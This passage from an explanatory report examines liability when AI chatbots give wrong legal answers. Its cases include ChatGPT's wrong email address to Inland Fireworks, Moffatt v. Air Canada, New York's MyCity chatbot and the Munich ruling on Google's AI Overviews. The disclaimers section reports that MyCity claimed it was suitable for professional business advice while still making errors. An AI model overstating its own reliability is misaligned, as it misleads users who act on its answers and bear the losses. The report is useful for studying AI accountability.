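Inland Fireworks, a company in Parkes, New South Wales, wanted to challenge notices under which the state's safety regulator had seized A$80,000 worth of its imported fireworks. It asked ChatGPT how to apply to the state's Industrial Relations Commission for a review, and ChatGPT gave it a wrong email address. The company sent its application there on 3 December (presumably 2025), a day before the deadline, and got no notice that delivery had failed. The commissioner refused to treat the application as valid or to allow more time, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents that relies on a report by the broadcaster ABC.

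This was a procedural error, and nothing in the entry suggests that ChatGPT misstated a duty in safety law. Comparing its answer with the statute would probably not have exposed the mistake, because legislation rarely includes email addresses. The company needed to check the Commission's website.

The company will lose the fireworks and faces an estimated bill of more than A$100,000 for destroying them. The review might have failed anyway, so the wrong address deprived the company of a chance to avoid those losses, and that chance was worth less than the full A$180,000.

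In another Australian case, two directors of Lanmar, a Canberra engineering firm, asked ChatGPT how to force out a third. ChatGPT treated the matter as employment law, although a director's position depends mainly on company law. The New South Wales Supreme Court later ordered the directors to sell the firm, as reported in The Lawyer Mag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*. The directors had already fallen out over their workloads, so ChatGPT's advice was only part of the cause.

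### The reader usually answers for the breach

A wrong explanation doesn't change the law, so a person who follows one has generally still broken the rule. This is often true even when the explanation came from the government. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired US Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. Navy staff described a limit that Congress had replaced four years earlier and gave him an official document with the same rule. He earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court refused to restore them because wrong advice from officials can't authorise a payment that the statute forbids.

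In Canada, a tax lawyer told the radio station CJME that people who file their taxes incorrectly after bad advice from the Canada Revenue Agency's call centres have no legal recourse. Some tax authorities waive penalties for people who relied on official advice, but those people usually still owe the tax.

Relying on a private explainer is normally a weaker excuse. The commissioner in the fireworks case said the case demonstrated the risk of relying on a chatbot "without sufficient verification".

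A reader who breaches the law by following a wrong explainer may be able to recover the loss from its publisher. Suppose the logistics company's vendor posts an AI-written guide that gives the minimum period for keeping logs as six weeks. Once Article 26(6) applies, the company follows the guide and deletes its logs after seven weeks. The company has breached the Act, and the regulator can still act against it. The company might recover its loss from the vendor, depending on their contract and on whether it was reasonable to trust the guide. If the company had asked a general-purpose chatbot instead, it would have to pursue the developer, whose terms probably warn users not to rely on the answers.

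### When the publisher has to pay

Courts and regulators have been less lenient with organisations that publish AI-written answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia considered the case of Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died. Air Canada's chatbot had answered that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim.

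Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, an argument the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

*Moffatt* was about a company's own policy, which Air Canada could have honoured by paying Moffatt the discount. But the publisher of an explainer of law can't make a wrong version true. New York could not have made it lawful for a restaurant to take its workers' tips by standing by the MyCity chatbot's answer. At a panel in March 2024, the city's small business commissioner alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." The Markup published its findings on MyCity the same month.

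A wrong AI summary can also harm the businesses it describes. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps, apparently because the system confused them with other companies. The Munich Regional Court granted an interim injunction on 28 May 2026, and the ruling became widely known in June. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) gives the date and describes the ruling as one of direct liability.

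The written judgment gave three grounds, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026): AI Overviews use their own words, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and victims would have no remedy if the law treated the overviews like ordinary search results. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google was set to appeal, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

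The first two grounds could apply to an explainer of law, which also rewords its sources and sometimes adds to them. But the publishers sued over false statements about themselves, so a business that broke the law after reading an AI Overview would need a different legal basis for a claim. The injunction doesn't provide one.

New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, issued AI guidance for businesses on 18 November 2026. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), the guidance explains that the existing Fair Trading Act makes businesses responsible for misleading chatbot answers and AI-written content, including content from tools they bought. The maximum penalty for a business is NZ$600,000 per breach. The Commission advises businesses to review AI-generated content before publishing it and to test their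 chatbots regularly.

The guidance is mainly about product claims, prices and reviews. Its reasoning would probably also apply to a payroll firm whose chatbot misstated its customers' duties on holiday pay, but News Wire reports no such example. An employer that underpaid its staff because of the chatbot's answer would still owe them the shortfall.

### Do readers notice?

*Objection Overruled!* (2025), by Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, reports three experiments on how the public judges AI legal advice, with a total of 288 people who were not legal professionals. Participants read legal advice, some written by lawyers and some by a language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on it.

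When participants didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers', and this result held in a second experiment. When they knew the source, they were about equally willing to act on either. In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the two apart and did slightly better than chance, scoring about 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

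The experiments compared sources rather than correct and incorrect advice, so they don't measure whether readers notice errors. People may also be more careful with a real legal problem than with a hypothetical one. But the results suggest that readers can't use an answer's style to decide how much to trust it, and that knowing a model wrote it doesn't make them much more cautious.

The people who publicised MyCity's errors were mostly reporters who had looked up the rules and, in the rent example, a lawyer who worked in the field. A restaurant owner who asks about tips because she doesn't know the rule has no such knowledge to check the answer against. However, the JUSTICE survey found that most people who take a legal dispute to a chatbot also use other help.

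### What disclaimers achieve

From the start, MyCity displayed a warning about incorrect content. After The Markup's report, the city made the notice more prominent and told users not to treat the answers as "legal or professional advice". The chatbot continued to make errors after this change, and when a reporter asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

A warning in the answer may not change what a reader does. In a 2025 case before Australia's Fair Work Commission, a worker named Deysel used ChatGPT to prepare a claim over his dismissal. ChatGPT advised him to consult a lawyer or a union representative, but he didn't, and the Commission called his case "hopeless", according to *Artificial intelligence folly called out by Fair Work Commission*, a note by the law firm Swaab. One case can't show how many other users follow such advice.

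Disclaimers don't reliably protect publishers either. Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. The Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users can verify the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

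A clear disclaimer might still help a publisher whose reader sues, because the reader usually has to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. The Commerce Commission's own guidance carries a disclaimer that it is no substitute for legal advice. Specific warnings are more useful to readers than general ones. The logistics company would know what to look up if it read "Another law may set a shorter period for keeping logs", but not if it read only "this is not legal advice", which applies equally to every sentence.

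### Compared with what?

The main argument for imperfect explainers is that many people would otherwise get no advice, or worse advice. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, provides some evidence for this. Auditors made 167 calls to the tax agency's staff between February and May 2025, and the report gives the results for general questions.

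| Topic | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

Charlie answered two of six questions correctly, which Hogan told the committee was better than callers with general questions could expect from staff. That is true for individual taxes, but staff answered questions about benefits and business taxes correctly more than half the time.

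Just over 10 million of the more than 32 million calls in the 2024–25 financial year reached an agent. If calls with general questions about individual taxes got through at the same rate, about one in twenty would have ended with an accurate answer (0.31 × 0.17 ≈ 0.05), although some callers would have used the automated services or tried again. The public AI tools' five out of six is high by comparison, and in the Vals test of legal research, AI systems scored higher than lawyers.

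Reading the law directly is not a safe alternative for everyone, as the example of the pizza shop owner and the regulation on improvements shows. But a wrong answer can also prompt people to act when they would otherwise have done nothing. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) describes a worker with a hopeless claim who ended up $1,230 worse off after faulty AI guidance. Without the MyCity chatbot, a restaurant owner who was unsure about tips might have left them alone.
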